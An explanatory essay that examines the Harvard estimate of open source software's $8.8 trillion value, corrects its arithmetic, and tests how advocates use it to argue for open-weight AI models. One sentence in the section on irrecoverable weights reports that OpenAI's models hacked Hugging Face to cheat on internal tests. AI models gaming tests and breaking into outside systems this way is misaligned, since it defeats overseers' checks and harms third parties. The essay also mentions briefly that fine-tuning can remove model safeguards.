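# The economic value of open source software as an argument for open AI models

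## What the Harvard study measured, and what $8.8 trillion means

Open source software is software whose source code anyone may use, study, change and share under its licence. Examples include the Firefox browser, the Python programming language and Linux-based operating systems. Brookings' *Strengthening digital infrastructure* notes that scattered volunteers often write it. Businesses build their own products on it, mostly without paying. In January 2024 Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou, researchers at Harvard Business School and the University of Toronto, published the working paper *The Value of Open Source Software*. They estimated that rewriting the most widely used open source software once would cost $4.15 billion, and that it would cost $8.8 trillion if every firm had to rewrite all the open source software it uses.

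Companies and advocates now cite the $8.8 trillion figure in favour of open-weight AI models. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, other people can download and run, usually without getting the training data. A closed model is available only as a service that its developer runs or licenses. Openness in AI comes in more degrees than openness in software. In TFiR's interview *Frank Nagle on the Economics of Open Source AI*, Nagle pointed out that some companies release only models while others open up data or infrastructure. The $8.8 trillion figure is an estimate for ordinary software in 2020 and does not cover any of these AI releases.

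### A good with no price and no sales count

Economists usually measure the value of a good by multiplying its price by the quantity sold. The price of open source software is usually zero (Hoffmann, 2025, *Public property as an economic factor*), and nobody knows the quantity, because the code is public and firms need not disclose that they use it. A bank could run its accounts on a free database for twenty years without adding anything to sales statistics.

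Earlier researchers had no price to work with, so they estimated value by replacement cost, which is what it would cost to hire programmers to write the same code again. Villa (2024), in *Eight triiiiiilllion dollars*, a post for the software company Tidelift, recalls an estimate that replicating the Debian operating system as it stood in 2000 would have cost between one and two billion dollars. Quantity, meaning how much the software is used, was harder to estimate. Web servers, a small part of open source software, were an exception because researchers can observe them from outside. Hoffmann cites American estimates of $2 billion for the Apache web server in 2012 and $4.5 billion for Apache and its rival nginx together in 2018.

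Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou kept replacement cost as the price but counted use much more widely, drawing on two sources. Census II, which the Linux Foundation and a Harvard laboratory released in 2022, records the open source code inside the products that firms make. BuiltWith, a commercial service, scans websites to identify the technology behind them. *Code for Free, Worth Trillions* (2025), a blogger's digest of the paper, reports 2.7 million observations of use and 261.7 million lines of code from Census II, and 142,794 observations and 82 million lines from BuiltWith's scans of 8.8 million websites. Only 18 packages (bundles of code that programmers install and reuse as a unit) appear in both sources, according to *The $9 Trillion Value Of Open Source*, so the researchers combined them.

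### From lines of code to dollars

To price a package, the authors counted its lines of code and put the count into COCOMO II, the Constructive Cost Model, a formula from software engineering that converts the size of a program into labour. A commenter in the Hacker News thread that zonkerdonker (2025) opened as *Harvard study* copied out the version in the paper:

effort = 2.94 × L^1.0997

Here L is the length of the package in thousands of lines, and effort is measured in person-months. The full model also has a multiplier for the difficulty of the project and the quality of the staff. The study sets it to one because this information was not available for each package. A package of 10,000 lines takes about 37 person-months to write, and a package of 100,000 lines about 465. Ten times the code needs 12.6 times the labour because the exponent is slightly above one.

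The authors then multiplied the labour by wages. heise online's *Harvard study* reports that they took salary data from the 30 countries with the largest shares of users on GitHub, the site where programmers host and share code. That gives a cost for each package. Call it cᵢ for package i, and let nᵢ be the number of firms that use the package, with each firm counted once however many of its products contain the code. The two headline values are then:

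supply-side value = Σ cᵢ = $4.15 billion

demand-side value = Σ (nᵢ × cᵢ) = $8.8 trillion

Dividing the second figure by the first gives about 2,120, the average number of firms using a package, weighted toward costly packages. The difference between billions and trillions therefore comes entirely from counting users. The study did not measure what a firm earns or saves by using the software. The economist Irina Telyukova made a similar point on Aker and Mull's podcast, in *The Value of Software with Irina Telyukova*, when she observed that the estimate leaves out the value of what firms go on to build.

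The estimate depends heavily on the wage assumed for programmers. *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026) gives a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion for the demand-side value. As the speakers on the podcast recalled it, the low end assumes that programmers in India do all the work, and the high end assumes that programmers in the United States do. The $8.8 trillion figure lies between them, and the wage assumption alone could make it too high by a factor of about three.

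Lines of code are a crude measure of effort and a worse measure of usefulness. The Hacker News commenter noticed that rewriting a package in a wordier language, with ten times the lines but no new functions, would raise its estimated value about tenfold. *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open Source* (2024) adds that a line count ignores maintenance and all the work that is not programming. Mike Mull, one of the podcast's hosts, shared the doubts but did not blame the authors, because he knew of no better method.

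Replacement cost also changes with programmers' productivity, even if use of the software stays the same. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) examines whether AI coding agents make it cheap enough for firms to adapt open source code or build their own tools. If agents halved the labour needed for each line of code, both of the Harvard study's values would halve. For that reason alone, the 2020 figure is a poor guide to what a rewrite would cost in 2026.

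### Where the trillions come from

The programming language Go accounts for more than half of the total. According to heise online, rewriting the Go packages once would cost $803 million, slightly more than the $758 million for JavaScript. But the demand-side value of the Go packages is more than $5 trillion, over four times that of JavaScript. Since the rewriting costs are so close, nearly all of that gap must come from the number of firms counted as users. The Go figures imply an average of at least 6,200 firms per package, about three times the average for the whole study.

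Chad Whitacre, who ran the open source programme at the software company Sentry, found this odd in *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”* (2024). He pointed out that Go was not among the ten most used languages in the GitHub ranking that the study cites. The study had added Go to its breakdown because its use was growing. Whitacre found no open data to check the result. The headline figure covers every language, so the breakdown by language probably does not affect it, but the user counts behind the breakdown do. If the true number of firms using Go packages were half the study's count, the total would fall by at least $2.5 trillion.

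Python packages, by contrast, come to only $55 million on the supply side, which surprised Telyukova, who had worked with Python for years. Mull had expected to see the popular Python web frameworks Django and Flask near the top of the website data, and wondered how well BuiltWith can detect from outside what a site runs on. The total depends heavily on two usage datasets that outsiders have not been able to audit, though none of this shows that it is too high or too low.

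The value is also concentrated among a few developers. Using records of activity on GitHub, the authors traced 96% of the demand-side value and over 93% of the supply-side value to 5% of developers, about 3,000 people. The Decoder's *Study* quotes them explaining that these developers contributed to many projects and did not just write a few very valuable ones. In *Funding the Five Thousand* (2024), Whitacre rounded the group up to 5,000 and multiplied by an average salary of $71,100 to get $355 million a year. He concluded that the world could pay everyone who maintains this software for under $1 billion a year. That $1 billion is a maintenance cost, and it is roughly one ten-thousandth of the demand-side value.

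### "3.5 times more"

The paper's other famous result is that firms would need to spend 3.5 times more on software if open source did not exist. Whitacre traced the arithmetic. The authors put worldwide spending on software in 2020 at $3.4 trillion, added the $8.8 trillion, and divided the sum by the original spending:

(3.4 + 8.8) / 3.4 ≈ 3.6

So firms would spend about 3.6 times *as much* as they do now, which is 2.6 times *more*. A bigger problem than that slip is that the sum adds one year of spending, $3.4 trillion, to the $8.8 trillion cost of writing a stock of code from scratch. Firms would not write all that code again the next year.

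National accountants measure yearly investment separately from the accumulated stock. In a paper that GitHub's *That's a wrap* (2025) summarises, Gizem Korkmaz and colleagues estimated that the United States invested $37.8 billion in open source software in 2019 and that the accumulated stock was worth $74.3 billion. Comparing the $8.8 trillion with a year's spending requires spreading it over the life of the code. If the rewritten code lasted ten years, the yearly cost would be $880 billion and total spending would rise to about 1.3 times its actual level. Code also needs upkeep, which the cost model leaves out. If upkeep took a further fifth of the full writing cost each year, total spending would be about 1.8 times its actual level. These lifetimes and rates are guesses, but any reasonable choice brings the multiple well below 3.6, even assuming that every firm writes everything for itself.

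### Would firms really write it all themselves?

To judge this last assumption, suppose a package costs $1 million to write and 2,000 firms use it, which is close to the study's average, and then the package disappears.

| What happens next | Times the code gets written | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| One team rewrites it and shares it freely | 1 | $1 million |
| Every firm rewrites it for its own use | 2,000 | $2 billion |
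| One company rewrites it and sells it at $5,000 a copy | 1 | $10 million |

The supply-side value corresponds to the first row and the demand-side value to the second. Most commercial software works as in the third row. *The Customer Is the Builder* gives the standard reason, which is that a vendor can spread development costs over many customers and a firm that builds for itself cannot. Of the $10 million the customers pay, $1 million goes on writing the code. The other $9 million, less the costs of selling and support, passes from the buyers to the seller, so it is a loss to the buyers but not to the economy as a whole.

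Whitacre's main objection is that the study uses the second row when the third is far more likely. A firm that needs software can buy it, borrow it or build it, and open source is the borrowing option. Without it, firms could still buy. His example is curl, a small program for transferring data that he guesses tens of thousands of companies use. Those companies would be unlikely to each write their own version. Somebody would write one and sell it to the rest. Telyukova raised the same alternative on the podcast, apparently independently of Whitacre.

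The Harvard study covers this case in an appendix. By Whitacre's reading, it puts the value at $177 million, about 50,000 times less than the headline figure. He concluded that without open source, firms would spend 1.00005 times what they spend now, or almost nothing extra. That goes too far, because the study estimates that writing the software once would cost $4.15 billion. Vendors who took in $177 million would never recover that, unless customers paid the $177 million repeatedly or it covers only some of the software. A more sensible minimum for the world with vendors is the $4.15 billion itself, about 0.1% of 2020 software spending. If vendors collected ten times their writing costs, as in the example, the total would be about $42 billion, or 1.2%. Whitacre's objection still holds, even though $177 million is too low to be the full cost.

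The amount vendors could charge determines how far the real total would be above the minimum. In the example, a price of $500 just covers the cost of writing the package, and no firm would pay more than $1 million, because it could write the package itself for that much. Total payments could therefore be anywhere from $1 million to $2 billion. They would reach $2 billion only if the seller had no rivals and could charge each customer the full cost of writing its own package. *Putting a Price Tag on Open Source* stresses, however, that a very profitable seller attracts competitors, and competition drives prices down.

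Many firms would also not pay anything like $1 million. As the Hacker News commenter pointed out, some use a package for one small function, or for a job that saves them a few thousand dollars a year. Instead of paying a large bill, such a firm would write the small part it needs, go back to doing the job by hand, or stop doing it. It would then lose the few thousand dollars, but the demand-side value counts the full cost of the package. If the study's counts and costs are right, $8.8 trillion is best read as an upper limit on what firms would lose if they had to replace the packages the study covers, and the true loss is probably much lower.

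The authors said they preferred the in-house calculation because of the "lack of data for a goods-market approach", in a passage that Whitacre quoted in an email to them. This reason has some merit, since estimating the cost of rewriting software requires only line counts and wages, while estimating the price of a product that nobody sells requires guesses about rivals and budgets. Telyukova suggested a partial solution that courts use in patent cases, which is to look at what comparable software sells for. Whitacre found the authors' reason unconvincing and asked them either to defend their choice properly or to make the market calculation the main one. No reply appears in his forum thread.

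Later statements by Nagle and Hoffmann do not settle the matter. GW OSPO's *Frank Nagle* (2025) introduces Nagle as chief economist of the Linux Foundation, the study's sponsor. He repeated the "3.5 times more" result without qualification in the foundation's *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy*. In January 2025, Hoffmann described the $8.8 trillion as what firms would spend if they had to "buy or develop" the systems themselves. That wording allows for buying from vendors, which the calculation leaves out.

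A better estimate would need a model in which firms respond to the loss of open source. Jeff Gortmaker built a model in which firms respond to policy changes in "Open Source Software Policy in Industry Equilibrium", a 2024 working paper. The first essay of his dissertation, *Open Source Software Production* (2025), also studies how government involvement affects the supply of open source. In the working paper, he simulated what would happen if the Chinese or American government restricted, discouraged or subsidised contributions to open source software. According to GitHub's summary, restrictions failed to raise domestic investment in open source, discouragement raised costs at home and worldwide, and subsidies raised domestic investment and lowered costs worldwide. Because he simulated policy changes rather than the disappearance of open source, his results can't replace the $8.8 trillion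 estimate. They do count against the idea that losing open source would cost almost nothing, since even discouraging contributions makes software more expensive in his simulations after firms have adjusted.

### What the count leaves out

A Bloomberg column republished by Advisor Perspectives (2024) argues that the figure is too low because it leaves out the savings from commercial vendors charging less to compete with free software. This effect is plausible, though the column doesn't estimate its size. It strengthens the case against Whitacre's figure of practically nothing, because the $3.4 trillion that firms already spend might rise without open source. The column also gives the cost of rewriting everything once as $4.15 trillion, which is a thousand times too high.

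Villa complains about the study's coverage, which leaves out operating systems and does not seem to include web browsers. Both are very large pieces of software, and open source versions run on servers, televisions and Android phones worldwide. The Stack quotes the authors calling operating systems "a substantial omitted category" and saying that their estimate is too low as a result. Adding Debian alone, at its 2000 valuation of one to two billion dollars, would raise the supply-side estimate of $4.15 billion by a quarter to a half.

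On the demand side, the same correction produces an implausibly large number. If 100,000 firms ran Debian and each had to write its own copy, the total cost would be $100 trillion to $200 trillion for one operating system. The whole world's yearly output is about $109 trillion, according to the figure Ann Schlemmer, head of the database company Percona, gave The Stack. Without a free operating system, firms would buy one, as many already do from Microsoft.

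## How the estimate is used to argue for open-weight AI

Advocates of open-weight models use the $8.8 trillion figure in an argument with four premises:

1. Open source software is worth trillions of dollars.
2. That value came from openness, and it spread widely.
3. Open-weight models are like open source software in the respects that matter.
4. Restricting open-weight models would forfeit comparable gains.

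The Harvard study supports only the claim that open source software is worth trillions of dollars, and its $8.8 trillion figure is an upper limit. It can't show that openness produced the value, because its method would give the same value to a free closed-source program of the same length with the same number of users. The rest of the argument for open-weight AI needs other evidence.

### Who has used the figure, and for what

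In February 2024, a few weeks after the paper appeared, Villa predicted that policymakers would notice a Harvard number in the trillions, and said Tidelift would use it "liberally" in its answers to federal consultations.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, had asked for comments on AI models with widely available weights. By 27 March, Chilson and Whitehair (2024) of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, had cited the multitrillion-dollar estimate and the 3.5 multiple in their reply, *Public Interest Comment*. They called the software's value and its presence in nearly every industry "concrete evidence" that the advantages of open source overwhelmingly outweigh the disadvantages. They extended the argument to models because data and computing power make training expensive, and a developer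 who shares the weights spares everyone else that cost. They concluded that the agency should start by presuming that open weights have significant benefits compared with any risks.

Hugging Face (2025), which runs the main website for sharing AI models, instead used the study to argue for subsidies when the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan. Most of its requests were for public computing power, datasets and research funding, and it said little about restrictions. It claimed a "2000x multiplier effect", in which $4 billion invested in open systems could generate $8 trillion for the companies using them. It added that the average country would lose 2.2% of its GDP without open source contributions, and that open source accounted for €65 billion to €95 billion of European GDP in 2018. Those two GDP figures measure yearly output, so they don't depend on the assumption that every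 firm rewrites everything. All three estimates are about software, but Hugging Face applied them to AI by writing of "open systems", a phrase that covers both.

Two months later the Linux Foundation published *The Economic and Workforce Impacts of Open Source AI*, a report commissioned by Meta, which develops the Llama models and releases their weights. The report reviewed earlier academic and industry work, according to the Linux Foundation's *Roundtable* (2025), the notice for a Washington event where the two organisations presented the findings. Meta's *New Study Shows Open Source AI Is Catalyst for Economic Growth* (2025) highlights a survey result that two-thirds of organisations believe open source AI is cheaper to deploy than proprietary models. The report applied the 3.5 multiple to AI, and in it Nagle predicted that open AI would have an even larger effect. In his June post for the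 Linux Foundation, he listed a detailed comparison of open and proprietary AI costs among the research still to be done.

Amanda Brock, head of the British industry body OpenUK, objected that the Llama models do not qualify as open source and that neither Meta nor the study acknowledged this, according to ITPro's *Meta faces new ‘open washing’ accusations with AI whitepaper*. Her objection matters to the argument because the 3.5 multiple comes from software that anyone may use and change, while Meta's licence for Llama forbids some uses.

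In April 2026, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, in which Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) wrote that Nagle's research puts an "$8.8T price tag" on open source. They wrote that free code makes it cheaper to start a company, so more companies compete and consumers pay less. They expected open AI to work in a similar way and cited a separate estimate that switching to open models would save $25 billion a year. They asked lawmakers to "ban the bans", to avoid imposing duties that open developers cannot fulfil, and not to hold developers liable for what others do with their models.

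In July, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a free model that rivalled the best American ones. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open models to prevent a serious cyberattack and protect the American lead. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), officials also weighed sanctions on Chinese laboratories that they accused of distillation, training a model on the outputs of a more advanced one.

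The industry answered on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which had more than 270 signatories by 3 August. The signatories recalled the open source pioneers of the 1980s, whose movement produced software that now supports most of the internet, and wrote that the United States faces "a similar choice" with AI. They gave no dollar figure. Hugging Face, the Linux Foundation and Andreessen Horowitz, which had each published the study's numbers, signed the letter, as did Meta. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, read the letter as an attempt to prevent limits on open models. He found the worry about such limits reasonable because the administration had effectively forced Anthropic's closed model Fable 5 off the market in June.

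Forlini doubted the high-minded language and pointed to the signatories' business interests. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and companies such as Replit build products on models that others develop. Anthropic sells access to closed models and did not sign. Critics, including David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused it of using safety concerns to defend its business. These interests are a reason to check the reasoning set out in the table.

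| Source | Software is worth trillions | Openness produced and spread the value | Models are like software | Restrictions forfeit the gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chilson and Whitehair | Stated | Partly stated | Stated, with a reason | Implied |
| Hugging Face | Stated | Stated | Assumed | Unstated |
| Nagle's post for the Linux Foundation | Stated as the 3.5 multiple | Stated | Assumed | Unstated |
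| Ramaswamy and Perault | Stated | Stated | Stated as a potential | Stated |
| The letter on Microsoft's site | Stated without a number | Stated | Stated | Stated |

### The "2000x multiplier"

Hugging Face's multiplier is the study's average number of firms using each package, not a return on investment. The $4 billion is the estimated cost of rewriting the packages, and nobody invested it.

Hugging Face's figure is also an average over successful projects, because the study covered widely used packages and left out the many open source projects that nobody uses. Suppose a government pays $1 million each for ten new packages, and 2,000 firms use one of them but none use the other nine. The successful package is worth $2 billion by the study's method, so the multiplier for the whole $10 million programme is 200, a tenth of what Hugging Face's figure would imply.

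Even a multiplier of 200 is right only if each of the 2,000 firms would otherwise have written the package itself. If a vendor would have sold it to them for $5,000 a copy, together they save $10 million, the same as the programme's cost, and the multiplier falls to 1. Public funding for open AI may still be worthwhile, but to make the case for it, advocates need to estimate how many firms would use the next model and what they would otherwise pay.

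### Cost cuts of "over 50%"

In his post for the Linux Foundation, Nagle combined the 3.5 multiple with "studies showing AI's ability to cut business unit costs by over 50%" and concluded that open source AI gives companies a strategic advantage. The 50% probably comes from *The state of AI*, a survey of 1,491 people by the consulting firm McKinsey in July 2024. Its chart of cost reductions has figures between 51% and 61% for six business functions.

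Those percentages are shares of respondents. Among people whose organisations used generative AI in supply chain and inventory management, 61% reported that it had lowered costs there. The cut was 10% or less for 39% of them, between 11% and 19% for 15%, and 20% or more for 7%. If those three groups saved an average of 5%, 15% and 30% respectively, and everyone else saved nothing, the overall average cut was about 6%. McKinsey found that more than 80% of respondents saw no tangible effect on their whole organisation's operating profit.

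The survey is from 2024, and companies may save much more with the models of 2026. But even a real 50% cut would be weak evidence for openness, because the question covered all generative AI, not only open models. A company that gets the same help from a closed model saves the same amount, minus any extra it pays for access. The gain from openness is that extra payment, plus the value of anything only an open model allows, such as keeping data in-house.

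### What a restriction would forfeit

Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou subtracted nothing from the $8.8 trillion for harm, such as break-ins through flaws in shared code. A large replacement cost therefore can't support Chilson and Whitehair's claim that the benefits outweigh the risks. They had better evidence in a review of 1,607 company codebases, which found open source components in 96% of them, including every one from aerospace, aviation and transport. Firms in those industries suffer when code fails, and they keep choosing open source. But this evidence covers only harm to the firms themselves, not to people who had no say in the choice, such as the victims of an attack that somebody planned with a downloaded model.

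The figure is also a total for all the open source software in the study at once. A rule on AI would remove some models and leave others:

loss from a rule = value of all available models − value of the models that remain

Suppose a firm saves $100,000 a year by running the most capable open model instead of a closed service, and a rule then bans that model. If the best open model still allowed would save the firm $80,000 a year, the rule costs it $20,000 a year. That loss doesn't depend on what the firm would have to spend to build the banned model from scratch.

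Different rules would cause very different losses. Ramaswamy and Perault report that 80% of developers who build with open source tools use Chinese ones, so a ban on Chinese models could be expensive for American firms. A requirement to test the most capable models before release would still allow the release of every model that passed, and the losses would come from the testing and the delay. The $8.8 trillion estimate is the same in both cases, so it can't help anyone choose between the two rules.

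Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argue for rules that depend on a model's capabilities and on evidence that it is safe. Among the ten most downloaded open-weight text models on Hugging Face, they found some about 400 times larger than others. A single policy for all ten makes little sense, because the small ones can do far less harm. They found few studies on the benefits of advanced open-weight models specifically, so they had to infer the possible gains from those of open source software, using the same 2.2% figure and European estimate as Hugging Face.

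Ramaswamy and Perault accept this kind of reasoning about risk. They praise the Commerce Department's 2024 report for assessing what harm open models add beyond the harm that closed models already make possible. By the same standard, the benefit of open models is what they add beyond what closed models already provide. Their $25 billion estimate is at least an attempt to measure that added benefit, unlike the $8.8 trillion figure.

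Their best reply is that a narrow rule can do more harm than it appears to. Developers who fear future rules may decide against releasing models that no rule yet covers. Some duties, such as a duty to revoke licences, would stop open releases altogether, because an open source licence can't be revoked. Ramaswamy and Perault believe early scepticism in Washington probably slowed open development in America. This is plausible, though they don't estimate how many releases it prevented.

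A fixed threshold would also cover more models every year. According to Özcan and colleagues, the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months. If that lag held, open models would reach a threshold set at the level of the best closed models within two years, and lawmakers would have to keep raising it to keep the rule narrow.

### Weights that nobody can recall

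A company that discovers a dangerous use of its closed model can change the model or cut off the user, but it can do neither after an open release. Özcan and colleagues explain that anyone can copy the weights indefinitely and can remove the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new data. Even well-meaning users can accidentally weaken the safeguards this way. The signatories of the letter that Microsoft published concede that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse.

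They reply that attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect and simulate attacks. They add that closed models can also be dangerous, because thieves can steal them, customers can misuse them, and they can fail in ways that outsiders don't notice. In one example from that month, OpenAI confirmed that its own models had hacked Hugging Face in an attempt to cheat on internal tests, as Forlini reported.

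Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a reply to the letter on 27 July. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and opposed a ban on Chinese ones, arguing that it would restrict law-abiding American businesses but not likely attackers. But he thought it at least as likely that broad access would help attackers more than defenders. In biology, for example, he fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years to build. He wants mandatory tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with less capable ones exempt.

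The letter's point about defenders is strongest in cybersecurity, where defenders who find a flaw first can often fix it quickly. It is weaker in biology, where a vaccine takes far longer to develop than a software patch. Defenders also don't necessarily need a public release, because a developer could give vetted security teams early access to a closed model. But those teams would depend on the developer, and a bank might not want to send details of its weaknesses to an outside company. Stolen weights are as hard to recall as published ones, but a thief may keep them private, whereas a release gives them to everyone at once.

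Amodei and the signatories agree that a blanket ban would be a mistake, so their dispute is mostly about testing. The relevant loss from testing is the value of the newest models during the delay. If a model would save its users $4 billion a year compared with the best alternative, a three-month delay would cost them $1 billion. Lawmakers would have to weigh that loss against the expected harm that the tests prevent, and the Harvard study didn't measure either the loss or the harm.

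## Whether the gains from open software carry over to AI models

The third premise in the argument for open-weight AI is that models are like open source software in the respects that matter. They are most alike in that, once someone has written a program or trained a model, another copy costs almost nothing, and one firm's use of it doesn't leave less for others. They differ when firms run a model, try to fix it, or wait for a better one.

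### Running costs

Running a trained model (inference) uses computing power every time, and a large model needs specialised chips. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) therefore call the most advanced models "impure public goods" in *If open source is to win, it must go public*. A pure public good is one that everyone can use and that one person's use does not diminish. Freely licensed weights come close to this, but nobody can use them until someone pays for chips and electricity. Tan and colleagues compare them to a free library so large that visitors can't find a book without hiring a guide.

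Defenders of open models reply that companies already solve this problem by hosting the models for a fee. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found 16 companies offering the open model DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered the closed GPT-5. Hosts of the same open model compete with each other, which pushes prices toward the cost of computing. Tan and colleagues answer that commercial hosting may not last and that Meta can revoke its Llama licence. The licence is a weakness, but hosting looks fairly secure when customers of one company can switch to any of 15 others.

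The cost of running AI models reduces the gain from openness but does not eliminate it. A firm that replaces a paid program with a free one saves the whole licence fee, but one that replaces a closed model with an open one must still pay for computing, so it saves only the part of the closed model's price above that cost.

### Repairs and improvements

A programmer who finds a fault in open source code can correct it and send the correction back to the project. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, argue that open weights don't allow this. Weights are a compressed product of the training data, which nobody can recover from them. Outsiders can fine-tune the model, but they can't retrain it on corrected data or move it to a different design. Apple built the core of its operating systems from other people's open source code, but nobody outside Meta could have built Llama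 3 from Llama 2, because Meta didn't release the training data.

Most developers of open models keep their training data private. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found none that disclosed its training data as fully as the standard definition of open source AI requires. Mozilla advocates open AI. More open models exist, but far fewer people use them. In May 2025, Tan and colleagues counted 6 million monthly downloads for a small Llama model and 29,000 for OLMo 2, a more open model of similar size.

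Defenders of open models can fairly answer that most software users never repair the software either. They install it and build on it, and open weights are enough for that. Nobel and colleagues agree that open models make products cheaper to develop and let outside researchers look for faults. But shared maintenance doesn't carry over, because no group comparable to the Harvard study's 3,000 key developers can fix other companies' models.

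Users can still help improve the next model. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) describes how a developer can use the fine-tuning methods, fault reports and applications that users produce to train a better successor. Across 62 pairs of successive models, an extra hundred developers building on a model was associated with a rise of 0.05 in its successor's quality, on a scale from 0 to 1. That would be a large effect, since the median open model in the data scored 0.17. But the average model had only 24 such developers, and the statistical evidence is weak. Companies with popular models may also have spent more on the next one. The developer must also pay for another training run before the model improves.

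### Why the study's method does not work for models

Suppose a model costs $100 million to train and 10,000 firms use it. The Harvard study's demand-side method would value it at $1 trillion, the cost of 10,000 separate training runs. But if the model disappeared, most of those firms would rent a closed model, and hardly any would train their own.

The gain is then the difference in price and quality, plus the value of control. Suppose each firm pays $20,000 a year to run the open model and would pay $120,000 for a closed one. If the closed model's higher quality is worth $30,000 a year to each firm, the open model leaves each firm $70,000 a year better off. Suppose 500 of the firms are hospitals that cannot send patient records to an outside company. Without the open model, they would have none, and each would lose $1 million a year in benefits.

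gain = 9,500 × $70,000 + 500 × $1,000,000 ≈ $1.2 billion a year

Even if the model stayed useful for ten years, the total would be about $12 billion, or 1% of the replacement-cost figure. It is unlikely to stay useful that long, because better models appear every few months. The hospitals are 5% of the users but receive over 40% of the gain, so control can matter a great deal even if few firms need it.

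Replacement cost can rise without any benefit to users, as it does when code is wordier. A model that cost $1 billion to train and was no more useful would be valued at $10 trillion. The example does leave out one real benefit of open models, which is that competition from them may keep closed developers' prices down. Nagle and Yue think this is likely, but they didn't measure it.

### The $24.8 billion in missed savings

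Nagle and Daniel Yue of Georgia Tech studied AI more directly, using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can reach hundreds of open and closed models through one connection. From May to September 2025 they recorded each model's price and its usage in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. They then matched each model to its scores on standard tests.

Open models accounted for about 21% of the tokens and 4% of the revenue. They cost an average of $0.23 per million tokens, 87% less than the $1.86 for closed models. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, the open models that people used scored about 90% as high as the closed ones. The best open models took an average of 27 weeks to match the best closed model's GPQA score in early 2024, and 13 weeks in early 2025.

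To estimate the missed savings, Nagle and Yue went through the closed models in use each week and looked for an open model that was both cheaper and better on a given test. Qwen 235B, for example, beat GPT-4.1 on GPQA by 0.75 to 0.67 and cost $0.18 per million tokens instead of $2.00. Wherever they found such a match, they moved all of the closed model's use to the open one. Total spending fell by 57% to 80%, depending on the test and the rule for choosing a replacement, with a median of 70.6%. They applied the median to an estimated world market of $35.1 billion:

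0.706 × $35.1 billion ≈ $24.8 billion

The $25 billion that Ramaswamy and Perault cite appears to come from savings that users could have made in 2025 but didn't. Some of those savings didn't require open models, because users could have moved to newer and cheaper closed ones, as Nagle and Yue note.

Nagle and Yue also estimated what users of open models would pay if they had to switch to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. The result, $350 million to $1.23 billion a year, is 20 to 70 times smaller than the missed savings and much closer to what open models were worth to their users in 2025. The estimate leaves out fine-tuned models, models that firms run on their own machines, and knowledge that spreads to other developers, so the full value was higher. Nagle and Yue compare this calculation to the Harvard study's, but here users buy a substitute instead of writing their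 own.

#### From one marketplace to the world

OpenRouter handled at most about 1% of the market. Nagle and Yue argue that its customers are unusually willing to try open models, and that other firms therefore probably miss even larger savings. Their argument is reasonable for firms that rent their models, but the data don't include firms that run open models themselves.

The size of the market is a bigger uncertainty. The $35.1 billion figure is extrapolated from an estimate of $8.6 billion for the first half of 2025 and implies that spending roughly tripled in the second half. If spending had stayed level, the year's total would have been $17.2 billion and the missed savings about $12 billion. Two other ways of sizing the market gave higher results, and the top of Nagle and Yue's range is $48.3 billion.

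#### Whether test scores measure quality

The estimate also assumes that a model with a higher test score is at least as good for the customer's work. Customers used open models 63% to 88% less than closed models with similar prices and scores. Either customers were overlooking good models or the scores did not measure something they cared about.

In Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, Nagle said that some firms wrongly believe that using an open model makes their private data public. But he also accepted that firms build whole systems around a closed model and that moving them is expensive. The $24.8 billion estimate does not subtract this cost.

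Data from a second marketplace suggest that quality is a large part of the explanation. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) covers July 2026 on the company's AI Gateway, where customers can change models by editing one line of code. Three in four of the larger teams changed at least a tenth of their mix of models that month. Anthropic still took 65% of the spending, at 4.4 times the average price of everyone else's tokens. A careful firm would also retest its product when switching, but customers who change models this often have probably noticed the cheap ones, and many still pay for Claude.

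Anthropic matters just as much to the 2025 estimate. In one week that September, it earned $2.7 million of the roughly $4.3 million that the ten largest developers took in on OpenRouter, so most of the missed savings depend on whether open models could have done the work that customers gave to Claude. A science test is a poor guide to whether they could. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* says that many advantages of the best closed models seem not to show up on public tests. The $24.8 billion estimate is therefore probably too high for the market it covers.

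### Usage, price and capability in 2026

Customers have since moved quickly to open models. In *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (2026), the investor Tunguz calculated from OpenRouter's data that open models had 69.1% of tokens in a weekly snapshot published on 2 June. This count includes only the models that the data list by name. The forum post *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026) compared developers instead of individual models and put the open share at 60% in mid-June, up from 40% in March. Open models had a majority on OpenRouter by the summer, but the exact share depends on the counting method. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most used models there in August had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese.

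Their share of spending is much smaller.

| Period | Marketplace | Open share of tokens | Open share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to September 2025 | OpenRouter | 21% | 4% |
| June 2026 | Vercel | 29% | under 4% |
| July 2026 | Vercel | 36% | 8.6% |

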